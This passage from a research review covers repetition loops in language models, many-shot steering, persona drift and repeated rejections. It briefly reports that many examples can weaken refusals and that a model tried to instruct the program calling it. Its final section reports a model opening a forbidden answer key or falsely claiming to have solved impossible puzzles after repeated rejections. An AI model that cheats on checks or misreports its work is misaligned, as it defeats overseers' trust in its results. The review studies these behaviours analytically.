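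The cache can make this worse when memory is short, because many programs then delete the tokens that have received the least attention. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive the most attention, so the program keeps them and discards the varied text that might have led the model out of the loop. A cache that keeps every token doesn't have this effect, because reusing a stored key gives the same result as recomputing it. The paper sometimes attributes the persistence of loops to cache reuse in general, but the argument is stronger for selective deletion.

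LoopGuard does not read the attention weights to find a loop. It monitors a sliding window of the output for three signs:

- few different tokens in relation to the length of the window
- text that a standard compression program can shrink a great deal
- a long series of steps at which the most probable token has a very high probability

LoopGuard edits the cache when enough of these signs appear together and the model has either stopped producing anything new or ended its text with an exact repeat. It keeps the first tokens, which usually contain the instructions. It also keeps an evenly spaced sample of the older text and some of the recent text, but leaves out the blocks it has identified as repeated. The model then continues from this shorter cache. If the loop returns soon, the next edit keeps less of the recent text.

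To test LoopGuard, Xu, Wu and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of tasks meant to provoke loops. In half of the benchmark, a model must extract names and facts from long news texts in a strict JSON format. In the other half, it receives a long story and must draft, correct and expand its own text, then repeat those steps. The models used greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens. A run counted as a loop if its output had low variety, compressed well and reached at least 2,480 tokens. LoopGuard lowered the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points.

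The effect is large, but the test conditions favour it. Greedy decoding produces far more loops than sampling does, and the second task explicitly requires the model to go over its text repeatedly. The definition of a loop also depends on length, so a repetitive answer that stopped after 2,400 tokens would not count. Deleting the repeated end of the context can break a loop, which fits the idea that the copies sustain it. This doesn't establish that the locked attention heads are responsible, because the deletion removes the copies for every head and also shortens the context.

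LoopGuard would not detect the repetition in the polling example without changes, because it monitors the text the model is currently generating, and the agent writes only one short call per turn. If its window were extended to earlier turns, the agent's correct behaviour would look like a loop. Deleting most of the 300 checks would make the agent less likely to repeat the check, but it would also remove the only record of how many it had made.

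### Training data or the trained network

Researchers disagree about why models tend to repeat themselves. Some attribute it to repetition in the training text, and others to the copying heads and repetition neurons in the trained network.

Li, Lan and colleagues reported in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that repetition in a model's output correlates with repetition in its training text, which is evidence that the training text contributes to the problem. They sorted the texts in each dataset by the share of two-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one in the same text, divided them into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. The output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training data.

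Sorting alone cannot isolate the effect of repetition, since the most repetitive sixth of a dataset may also contain more lists, tables or legal formulas. They therefore ran a second experiment on complete datasets. During training, they randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention with a probability of 60 per cent. As a control, they trained other models with random words hidden at the same rate. The table gives the percentage of duplicate two-word sequences in the output with greedy decoding.

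| Dataset | Normal training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47 | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| FreeLaw | 52 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
| OpenWebText2 | 74 | 63 | 25 | 5 |

Hiding repetition worked much better than hiding random words. It also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On Wikitext-103, perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the control, so some of what the models failed to learn was useful.

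Training data also affected repetition in a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Before any further training, 48 per cent of the two-word sequences in its output were duplicates. This fell to 15 per cent after training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, but rose to 54 per cent after training on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia text. The benefit of instruction training therefore seems to depend on the text used.

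Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 finished models. The test starts with two random tokens and takes the model's most probable next token. It then drops the older of the two starting tokens and repeats the step with the new pair. Some of these sequences end with the model repeating one token forever. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 random starts per model ended this way.

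Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are transformers of similar size, both trained on the Pile, but 43 per cent of starts ended in endless repetition of one token in Pythia, against 5 per cent in GPT-Neo. Across model sizes, the rate was 37 to 80 per cent for four Pythia models and 0 to 5 per cent for three GPT-Neo models. Most of the seven models reached the line break more often than any other token, after which Pythia kept repeating it and GPT-Neo went on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data determine which tokens the sequences reach and that something in the trained network determines whether they stay there.

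This result does not refute Li and colleagues, as Vera Zúñiga also stresses. Li and colleagues changed what a model could learn from repetition and showed that training data affect its output. Vera Zúñiga kept the data fixed and found that other factors affect the output too. This would count against a claim that the data alone determine the outcome, but Li and colleagues had allowed that architecture and size may contribute.

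The comparison also doesn't show which other factor matters, because the two families differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and many smaller choices. Two Pythia models, one trained on the full Pile and one on a version with near-duplicates removed, gave similar results. But the second model made about one and a half passes through its smaller dataset, so it was trained on much of its text twice.

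The two studies also measure different behaviours. With a context of two tokens, an induction head has almost no earlier text to match, so the test provides little evidence about loops that grow with the number of copies. When Vera Zúñiga widened the context to 16 tokens, the share of starts ending in one repeated token fell to zero in four of six models. Putting nine tokens of other text before the start could also change a model's result substantially.

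The two explanations may describe successive stages of the same process. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider link the formation of induction heads to statistics of the training data, including how often pairs of tokens recur. A network trained on text with recurring pairs can predict it better by developing a head that looks back for them. The experiment by Li and colleagues fits this account as well as their own, because hiding repeated words from attention removes much of what an induction head would learn from. They did not examine the heads of their trained models, so it is unknown whether the less repetitive models had weaker copying circuits or only used them less.

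## Loops in the written reasoning of models

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often runs to thousands of tokens and contains a lot of near-repetition even when nothing has gone wrong. The model restates the problem, checks a result again, or drops an approach and starts over from the same facts. A long chain of thought can therefore supply the repeated text that self-reinforcement depends on.

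Models spend a substantial part of their reasoning confirming results, according to a review of earlier work in *Know When to Stop* (2026). These checks rarely catch an error, and suppressing them shortened the reasoning by 20.3 per cent.

Looping is still a practical problem. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centric models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes an extra training stage that the developers used on all six to counter looping.

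### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive text units) at least 20 times. The table gives the looping rates at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

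| Model | Looping responses (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |

These rates depend heavily on how a loop is defined. With 10-grams and a threshold of ten appearances, QwQ-32B's rate rises from 4 to 49 per cent. However, nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression the solution needed many times.

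Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of responses to the hardest problems and 13 per cent to the easiest. The Phi-4 models instead looped more on easy problems, because they often reached the answer and then generated repeated statements that they were about to present it.

The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, their teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the students' extra looping to errors in learning. This is a strong argument about the gap between 4 and 30 per cent, but it doesn't explain why the teacher loops at all.

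They also compared the two models from the same starting point. In one problem, the student kept restating that the letters of a two-letter word were in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the student's text just before the final loop and let each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. When the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of 50 teacher continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of 50 from the student.

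On a second problem, when the teacher continued from an early point in the student's text, it found the mistake and solved the problem every time. When it continued from a later point, after the student had repeated itself repeatedly, all its greedy continuations repeated the student's loop. A repetitive context may therefore make a model loop even if the model would not have produced that context itself, but this is only one trace, and the later point was also in the middle of a different calculation.

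### How a learning error becomes a loop

Pipis and colleagues built a task with a fixed list of possible steps, because real reasoning has none. They trained small transformers on walks through a graph. A start node leads to a root, where five paths branch off to separate end points, one of which is the goal. At every node, the training walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the root is hard because only the far end of a path shows whether it leads to the goal.

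Suppose that a model cannot tell *n* paths apart. Let *p* be the probability of returning in the training walks, $q_0$ the probability that the model gives to returning, and $q_i$ the probability it gives to path *i*. Training minimises the average loss

$$-p\ln q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

The minimum is at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$. With five paths, returning to the start keeps its probability of 0.3, while each path gets only 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the start every time, even though the training walks moved forward more than twice as often as they returned. With two paths, each would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would take one of them. Pipis and colleagues call this effect risk aversion.

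A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as the calculation predicts. With greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root and reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases, whereas guessing a path would have reached it in 20 per cent. With shorter paths, it learned the right choice and stopped looping. Smaller models looped even on the shorter paths: a two-layer model returned from the root to the start 10 times on average, and a one-layer model 53 times.

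Loops also appeared in a second task that involved no hard choice. The training walk picks a path at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the path was wrong. The trained model's probabilities were close to the correct 20 per cent per path, but its small errors favoured the same paths each time it was back at the start. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into repeated trips down one or two paths, and the model reached the goal in only 44 per cent of cases.

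Copying its own earlier choices cannot fully explain the model's repetition, because its second-ranked choice, which greedy decoding never takes, was also the same in 60 per cent of consecutive visits. The loops disappeared when the training walks slightly favoured paths they had not yet taken.

Self-reinforcement, where each repetition makes the next more likely, had a separate cause. In a version of the first task where the walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's probability of returning stayed roughly constant however often it had already returned. When the researchers made one in a thousand training walks an endless loop, that probability rose towards 1 as a loop continued. A very small amount of repetition in the training data can therefore make loops harder to leave, even if something else starts them.

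### Why a higher temperature helps only partly

Raising the temperature largely removed verbatim loops from the open models, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. The network's logit for the step that would make progress is too low at any temperature, so the sampler needs more attempts to select that step.

In the hard graph task with some exploration of wrong paths, the model's responses at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72 per cent of cases. In the graph task with only small errors, the lengths were almost the same, at 29.6 and 29.9 tokens. A higher temperature is therefore a reasonable remedy for small errors, but when errors are large it leaves responses much longer than necessary. These figures come from models retrained after a padding fault affected the first version of the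 synthetic experiments.

Sampling also leaves much repetition that a search for exact copies would miss. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many failed attempts at AIME 2025 repeatedly resumed from a step the model had already found to be wrong. Switching from greedy decoding to top-p sampling lowered the share from 83 to 48 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 52 to 38 per cent for one with 7 billion. These shares cover only failed attempts, so they aren't comparable with the loop rates above.

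### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loop. A numerical loop is a repeating string of digits more than 500 tokens long in total, and a statement loop repeats one or more sentences. The paper's benchmark has 300 long calculations, such as square roots and long divisions, and 400 puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi. It is called LoopBench, the same name as LoopGuard's benchmark, but the tasks are different. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of loop, numerical before the slash and statement after it.

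| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31 / 61 | 17 / 45 | 15 / 4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21 / 45 | 14 / 36 | 11 / 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 / 10 | 19 / 10 | 9 / 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 / 8 | 26 / 4 | 18 / 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20 / 33 | 28 / 13 | 39 / 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 50 / 1 | 25 / 1 | 19 / 0 |

Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models and became rare at temperature 1. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model and persisted at high temperature. In Phi-4-reasoning they even became more common. The settings also differed in top-k and top-p, so temperature may not account for the whole change.

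Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues write that they chose the limit of 500 because no task requires more digits. But one of their sample tasks is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop in any model that uses one token per digit.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. The data in the table may partly explain the difference. In the R1-Distill-Qwen models, which both groups tested, both kinds of loop were rarer in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, numerical loops were more common in larger models. Combining results across model families and kinds of loop can hide a trend within one family.

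To see how statement loops begin, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over each sentence and sorted these averages into 200 clusters. The averages started to cycle through the same few clusters before the text itself repeated. At that stage the wording still varied, but the sentences kept returning to the same doubts, often opening with words such as "Wait" or "But". Once exact repetition began, the probability of the next token jumped close to 1.

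During loops, attention concentrated on the attention sinks at the start and on the last 128 tokens. Duan and colleagues argue that this pattern makes loops nearly inescapable, but they did not alter the attention, so the loop could have caused the pattern. Their remedy also shows that many loops can be escaped. When they inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer." after three repetitions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80 per cent of statement loops. They did not report how many of the answers were correct.

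They also tried to predict statement loops. A classifier gives each sentence *i* a score $x_i$ based on the model's internal state, and a running total collects whatever exceeds the normal level *r*:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

The method raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 per cent of loops before the repetition began, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of normal responses. The test sets contained about as many loops as normal responses, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rarer. If one response in ten looped, only about one alarm in five would be correct for Qwen3-8B, where the method caught 64 per cent of loops and raised false alarms in 30 per cent of normal responses.

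### Changing a few neurons

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies loops that occur when Google's Gemma 4 models are asked for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of the TV series *The Wire*. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase exactly until it reaches the token limit. In a soft loop, the list continues but its entries become identical. The smallest model, E2B, listed 47 mostly correct constellations and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

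The largest model, 31B, looped in 13 of 64 responses when it reasoned first and in 1 of 64 when it did not. Reasoning made little difference in the other three models.

The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to a loop's next token, edited the most promising neurons and tested the edited models on complete responses. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output in E2B removed all 13 loops from 128 responses, but they had selected that neuron using the same prompts and random seeds. In 96 new responses, the edit removed five loops and introduced three, so the total fell only from six to four.

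Larger edits worked better on new responses. The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, so the researchers switched off experts in this model instead of neurons.

| Model | What they changed | Loops in 96 responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 |

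Random edits of the same size did clearly worse in E4B but about as well in 26B, so the choice of experts may not matter in 26B. All the loops occurred on rephrased versions of the original prompts, which makes this a weak test of how the edits perform on other tasks. The edited E2B also ended its responses on its own in 78 per cent of cases, down from 91.

The best place to prevent a loop in E2B was different from the place where the model produced the loop's next word. In one constellation loop, the next word had a probability of 0.99997, and switching off the feed-forward block in layer 13 lowered it to 0.017. But the neuron whose reversal prevented loops is in layer 10, and switching it off at the same point changed the probability by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues think the neuron's small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens, which would fit the distinction Lee and colleagues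 drew between entering a loop and staying in one.

### Fewer loops but fewer finished answers

A third failure became common in the two larger models at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The models revisited an uncertain fact, such as an episode title, for thousands of tokens, rejecting each version and starting over in different words. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping, but *Jais 3* uses "doom loop" for exact repetition. "Endless self-correction" is a less ambiguous name for the cases that never become exact repetition. The table shows the outcomes of 48 responses per setting to the three prompts that caused the most trouble.

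| Setting | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Ended by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, edited, penalty of 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, edited, penalty of 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

The edits roughly halved the number of loops, but even fewer responses finished than before. Adding a multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.15 helped many more responses finish, especially in 26B, although the number of loops in 26B rose.

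A stronger penalty of 1.30 seriously damaged E4B's output. The model reached the token limit in 22 of 30 attempts to write a Rust program, and at least 20 of those attempts contained invented or invalid code. In one, it replaced the command "writeln!", which it had already used, with the nonexistent "writable!". The penalty also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The 31B model wrote clean code at the same setting, so the safe strength of a penalty depends on the model.

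Training against loops had a similar limitation. Final Token Preference Optimization, the method used for the Jais 3 models, trains a model on preferred alternatives at the point where a loop begins. In a test on Qwen3.5-4B, it reduced looping responses from 181 of 400 to 0, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the token limit. Some may have been making progress and needed more tokens. Training for longer brought back some loops and lowered the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 88 to 15 per cent.

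### Whether these are one failure

Verbatim loops and endless self-correction often occur one after the other. In the statement loops that Duan and colleagues analysed, the model repeated the same reasoning in different words before it repeated itself exactly. The student model with the alphabetical words did the same. Both failures can also start from the same difficulty, such as a step the model can't find or a fact it doesn't have.

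Different mechanisms seem to sustain verbatim and rephrased loops. A verbatim loop gives induction heads long exact matches and can end in the locks that Chen and Wang measured. Rephrased text offers shorter matches and leaves several plausible next tokens, so the model is unlikely to lock onto one exact continuation. It can still return to the same point if every approach it tries ends in the same contradiction. The Gemma edits support this distinction, since they made exact copies rarer without giving the model the missing episode title.

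Numerical loops may need a separate explanation, because they are common in models without reasoning training and the calculation itself can produce the first repeated digits. The Phi-4 models state a finished answer again and again, which does not fit the account based on hard steps either.

Counts of loops can obscure these differences. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) labels persistent looping and excessive reconsideration separately, but counts a response that meets both definitions only as a loop. Researchers would need to record the order of events to learn how often one turns into the other. They could also test the causes by adding the correct episode titles to the prompt. If endless self-correction stopped but some verbatim loops continued, missing knowledge would be the more likely cause of the self-correction, and copying the more likely cause of the remaining loops.

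## Experiments with many similar examples, claims or messages

Researchers who supply the repetitive text themselves, instead of studying what a looping model writes, can choose what repeats, how often, and how closely the repetitions match. They have done this most systematically for many-shot steering, where the context holds many examples of the behaviour they want.

### How behaviour shifts with the number of examples

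Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how many examples it takes to change a model's answers. In each example, a user asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the model answered yes or no. All the answers in a prompt fitted one persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. "Yes" fitted the persona for only half of the statements, so always agreeing would not have matched it. Llama-3.1-8B answered a new question after 0 to 128 examples. The probability of the persona's answer stayed low at first, rose quickly around 50 per cent and levelled off near its maximum.

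The paper explains this S-shaped curve with Bayes' rule. It treats the model as if it were updating the odds that the answers come from the persona. The logarithm of these odds starts at a value *b*, which is negative for an unusual persona, and every fitting example raises it. Later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the *n*th example adds evidence in proportion to 1/*n*^α, because a model's prediction error falls by a similar power law as examples accumulate. The sum of these contributions over *N* examples is approximately γ*N*^(1−α), where γ is a constant. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) derives the same term for a network's progress during training. The probability of the persona's answer is then

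$$P(N)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

With invented values of −6 for *b*, 1.5 for γ and 0.5 for α, the log-odds are −6 + 1.5√*N*, which gives this curve:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −3 | 5 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18 |
| 16 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82 |
| 36 | 3 | 95 |
| 64 | 6 | 99.8 |

The first four examples add as much to the log-odds as examples 17 to 36, but they raise the probability by less than 5 percentage points, while the later twenty raise it by 45. Gradually accumulating evidence can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

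The two behaviours are equally likely at

$$N^{*}=\left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the invented case, the crossover comes at 16 examples. If *b* were −12, it would come at 64. Bigelow and colleagues also added a fixed vector to the model's internal state that pushed the model towards the persona. In their formula this shifts *b*, and raising *b* to −3 would lower the crossover to four examples.

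The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. It worked about as well for Llama-3.1-70B, which took up the personas after only a few examples. The researchers calculated these correlations on strengths of the added vector that they had left out when fitting the formula. They had not left out larger numbers of examples, so the result doesn't show whether the formula works beyond 128 examples. They had also picked tasks on which they expected the behaviour to approach 100 per cent within that range. Many examples can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

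The formula describes a switch to a behaviour the model can already produce. Gains are less reliable when the examples have to teach the model something new. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) increased the number of examples from 8 to 512 on prediction tasks with tabular data. Accuracy rose by about 4.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 per cent for o3-mini, although o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512 examples. A model trained specifically for such prompts gained over 15 per cent. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), results on open-ended tasks tended to keep improving with more examples, up to the limit of 128. But on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the tested models with 4 examples and the worst with 128.

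### Different examples and identical copies

Under Bayes' rule, an example is evidence for a persona if it is more likely under that persona than under the alternative. A text known to be an exact copy of an earlier example is equally likely under both, so it adds nothing to the log-odds, and *N* should count only different examples. On the invented curve, 100 different examples raise the persona's probability above 99.9 per cent, while one example shown 100 times leaves it at about 1 per cent.

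A language model does not necessarily discount copies in this way, because self-reinforcement makes repeated text more likely whether or not it carries information. But Hu and colleagues proved that the effect of repeating one claim approaches a limit, whereas under the formula for different examples, the effect keeps growing toward certainty if α is below 1.

To compare the effect of repeating an example with that of adding a new one, researchers would have to vary the number of copies and the number of different examples separately. They could fill 64 places in a prompt with 64 different examples, with eight examples shown eight times each, or with one example shown 64 times. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples they sampled, and Hu and colleagues varied the number of copies of one claim. The two studies also used different models and questions, so their results can't be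 combined to estimate how many copies have the same effect as one new example.

The agent that polls a server falls between these cases. Its 300 "pending" replies look almost identical, but each is new information because it gives the status at a different minute. The agent therefore has good reason to expect another "pending" at the next check, but it should not disregard a "ready" when one arrives.

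### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating a prompt exactly can improve the answer, even though the copy adds no evidence. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias gave seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek two consecutive copies of each prompt in a single message. Across 70 combinations of model and test, the repeated prompt did significantly better than the single prompt in 47 and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was a lenient 10 per cent, but chance alone would have produced only a few significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

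The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. In one, the prompt is a list of 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?" Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33 to 97.33 per cent.

According to Leviathan and colleagues, repetition helps because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the list before the question appears, but every name in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including the question. Results on multiple-choice tests fit this explanation, because repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than after it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit does not come from length. A third copy often brought further large gains on the list tasks but made little difference on most others.

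When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy. The tested models date from early 2025 or before. *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, a vendor's report on its own tests, describes gains on 13 newer models.

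*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor harmed models' answers to questions about passages of text. This is compatible with the result for repeating the whole prompt. If the extra copies of the question come after the passage, the passage's tokens still can't draw on the question. Repeating the whole prompt adds a second copy of the passage after the first copy of the question, so the tokens in that second copy can draw on it.

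### Drift over many turns

As a conversation gets longer, a model may gradually stop following its opening instructions. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked whether this drift keeps growing. In one task, a model rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules for length, format and academic tone, while the user increasingly asked for a more conversational style. In the other, a model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a product. At each turn, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1.

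The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing over runs of about eight to ten turns. To explain this, Dongre and colleagues propose that the expected change from one turn to the next depends on the current divergence *D*:

$$\Delta D = c-kD$$

Divergence then rises when it is below *c*/*k* and falls when it is above it. If *c* is 3 and *k* is 0.5, a divergence of 10 would fall to 8, then 7, and approach 6.

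The fitted values only weakly support such a restoring force. A series of unrelated random numbers would also give a *k* of about 1, because a lower number usually follows an unusually high one. For Llama-3.1-70B, *k* was 1.05 without reminders and 1.01 with them. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, it was 2.44, and any value above 2 makes the swings around *c*/*k* grow with each turn. The measurements themselves are better evidence because they stay flat, but they cover only short conversations.

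Restating the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence in the customer task and raised another model's 1-to-5 scores for alignment with the goal.

| Model | Divergence, without and with reminders | Score, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6 to 12 per cent, and the score rose by 16 to 27 per cent. The estimated equilibrium *c*/*k* fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

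Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found a much larger change in longer conversations. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms in those four turns on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

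The researchers tried several ways of restoring the persona, all of which added a message to the context for the next reply only. Some added it on a fixed schedule, and others when the score had moved too far from its starting value. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after the eighth turn, the earliest it could take effect.

| Added message | Final score | Decline slowed by (%) |
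|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22 |
| Two-sentence reminder, after a shift | 10.6 | 27 |
| Full persona description, fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35 |
| Full persona description, after a shift | 12.9 | 38 |
| Instruction about the behaviour that had shifted | 18.9 | 87 |

None of the messages stopped the decline, and their effects wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about five points in stretches without an added message and hardly changed in stretches with one, although the stretches without one also include the early decline. The specific instruction worked best, perhaps because it contained new information about the student's recent behaviour, while the others only repeated the original prompt.

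The two studies are compatible, because a conversation could settle on one measure within ten turns and still change on another over 28. The shop's agent also brings up the customer's goal whenever it asks about the order, whereas the student's friend never mentions the persona. Some of the decline in the student's score may come from the subject matter, since a student who has already described a distracting lesson may move on to something else. However, the specific instructions kept the score much higher, so the persona could still be expressed late in the conversation.

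Neither study isolates the effect of repetition, because the turns in their conversations differ from one another. The rewriting task also includes requests that conflict with the original rules, so part of that drift comes from the model following the latest message.

Conversations between models can become repetitive even when neither model is prompted to repeat itself. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models exchanged messages of up to 50 tokens. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing text similar to what they had received. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed conversations for 200 rounds and tried to prevent this by penalising text similar in meaning to recent messages. The penalty did not help, as average diversity within a conversation was 0.110 with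 it and 0.144 without it, and diversity between separate conversations fell by about half, from 0.214 to 0.108.

### The same message sent many times

The blog post *Persona Drift* gives a second-hand account of an incident at OpenAI in which an automated loop kept asking a model for the time. The model eventually tried to give instructions to the program calling it. This is close to the polling example, but few controlled experiments have used repeated user messages, and those were much shorter than 300 turns.

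Most of these experiments repeatedly reject the model's answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer in slightly different words, up to seven times. Another model rated the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth, and some replies broke down into incoherent capitals and emojis. Over 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of at least 5. Google's Gemini models also produced distressed replies. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1 per cent of conversations reached that score.

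Soligo and colleagues then changed one part of the conversation at a time. When they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", the scores stayed at about 1.7, so seven similar messages alone did not raise them. When they kept the rejections but replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, about 14 per cent of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80 per cent in the full conversation. Much of the effect therefore depends on the model's own earlier text. The placeholder removes both the emotional wording and the failed attempts, so the test doesn't show which matters more.

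Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers reduced the share of high scores across all the tests from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The tendency is unlikely to be a general consequence of repeated messages, since so little training almost removed it.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected the model's answers with the same message each time: "Still wrong. Think harder." They compared each conversation with one that had the same task and number of turns but no rejections. They tested only Gemma 3 27B. After seven rejections on impossible puzzles, its final reply scored 5.83 for frustration, compared with 3.08 without rejections. After four rejections on ordinary requests, it scored 4.58, compared with 0.33 without rejections. Frustration fell to almost zero after one neutral message.

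They also tested whether rejections affect what the model does next. After up to seven rejections or neutral replies, the model was given a chance to break a rule, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases after seven rejections and 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. The rejections did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

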